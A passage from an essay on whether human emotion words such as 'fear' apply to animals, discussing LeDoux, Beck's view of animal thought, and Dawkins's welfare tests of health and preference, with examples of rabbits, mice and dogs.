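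LeDoux would object to calling what researchers measure "fear". Paul and colleagues report that he thinks the word implies a conscious experience like a person's. Someone who reads that a drug reduces fear in mice will probably imagine that the mice feel less afraid, though the researchers may only have measured how long they froze. Kret and colleagues note that LeDoux doesn't deny that animals have feelings. But he thinks survival circuits are active alongside conscious feelings without causing them, so measuring the circuits can't show what an animal feels.

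Kret and colleagues' own example illustrates his worry. They say that feelings are mostly inaccessible to science, yet they describe the chimpanzee as "feeling scared". They also recommend reporting exactly what the animal did, so that other people can interpret it differently. That safeguard works well for scientists who read the whole paper, but less well for people who see only a headline.

Neutral terms can mislead too. *Bridging the Gap* notes that some readers take "fear-like" to mean that an animal has no feelings, while others take it to mean that researchers have confirmed that it does. The paper still uses such terms, provided that a researcher explains them. It also describes a use for *critical anthropomorphism*, which treats a person's impression of an animal as a hypothesis to test. For example, someone may start by thinking that a mouse looks frightened, as long as they then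 work out what would show that it isn't.

### Thoughts that don't fit into sentences

Perhaps no human word could describe an animal's state exactly. Suppose a dog chases a squirrel up an oak and barks at the trunk. Saying that the dog thinks the squirrel is in the oak seems inexact, because the dog presumably doesn't know what an oak is. "In the tree" isn't much better, since the dog may not group oaks with pines. Some philosophers have concluded from such cases that animals don't really have thoughts.

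The philosopher Jacob Beck suggests that animals may have thoughts in a different format from human sentences. A thermometer represents temperature by the continuously varying height of a column, which a sentence such as "it is warm" doesn't capture exactly. Animals might represent quantities similarly. If a pigeon has a rough sense of how many times it has pecked, that sense might not correspond to "forty", "about forty" or any other phrase. We then couldn't say exactly what the pigeon thinks, but that wouldn't be evidence that it thinks nothing.

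Part of this argument carries over to emotion. An animal's fear may vary continuously in strength and blend into other states, while a word such as "afraid" either applies or doesn't. Saying what the animal is afraid *of* raises the same difficulty as the sentence about the oak. A mouse that smells a cat may not be afraid of a cat as such, because it may have no concept that covers only cats.

But we can say that a mouse is afraid without translating its thoughts exactly, just as we can truthfully say that a dog sees something without being able to put everything it sees into words. "Afraid" might correctly classify the mouse's state while leaving out most of its details. Human feelings, such as pain, are also hard to describe exactly. Beck's argument is therefore a reason to expect human emotion words to be imprecise when applied to animals, but not to think they are always false.

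The argument is stronger if Barrett is right that an emotion depends on the concept a creature applies to its own state. A mouse's concept might then have a format that no human word matches, which would make its emotion hard to name. The format matters much less on Adolphs's view, which identifies an emotion by what it does.

### What the choice of word changes

A rabbit sits hunched at the back of its cage and hardly moves. It may be frightened, in pain or bored, and each needs a different remedy. The wrong one can make matters worse, because new objects that would interest a bored rabbit might alarm a frightened one, and leaving a sick rabbit in peace could delay its treatment. The owner couldn't use a judgement bias test to choose the right remedy.

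*Reading between the whines* gave people written descriptions of cats and dogs behaving defensively, and found that the emotion people perceived in the animal predicted how they would intervene. Fear and anger are the most common reasons for such behaviour, but people often find them hard to tell apart. Someone who mistakes a frightened dog for an angry one may scold it and frighten it more.

The animal behaviour researcher Marian Dawkins proposes caring for animals without first settling what they feel, by asking whether they are healthy and whether they have what they want. A vet can examine a rabbit for illness and injury. Its owner can find out what it wants by giving it a choice, for example between a cage with a hiding place and one without. Researchers can also see how hard an animal will push at a heavy door to reach something.

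These tests don't depend on whether the rabbit's state should be called "fear", or even on whether it is conscious. But what animals want isn't always good for them (many will overeat if they can), which is one reason Dawkins also considers health. And an animal can choose only between what people offer it, so if both cages are bad, its preference shows only which is less bad.

Human emotion words can help an owner decide what to offer an animal, and the animal's choice can then test the guess. If the rabbit goes straight into a hiding place and stays there, fear becomes more plausible than boredom. If it still sits hunched and won't eat, the owner should consider pain, even if the vet found nothing the first time.
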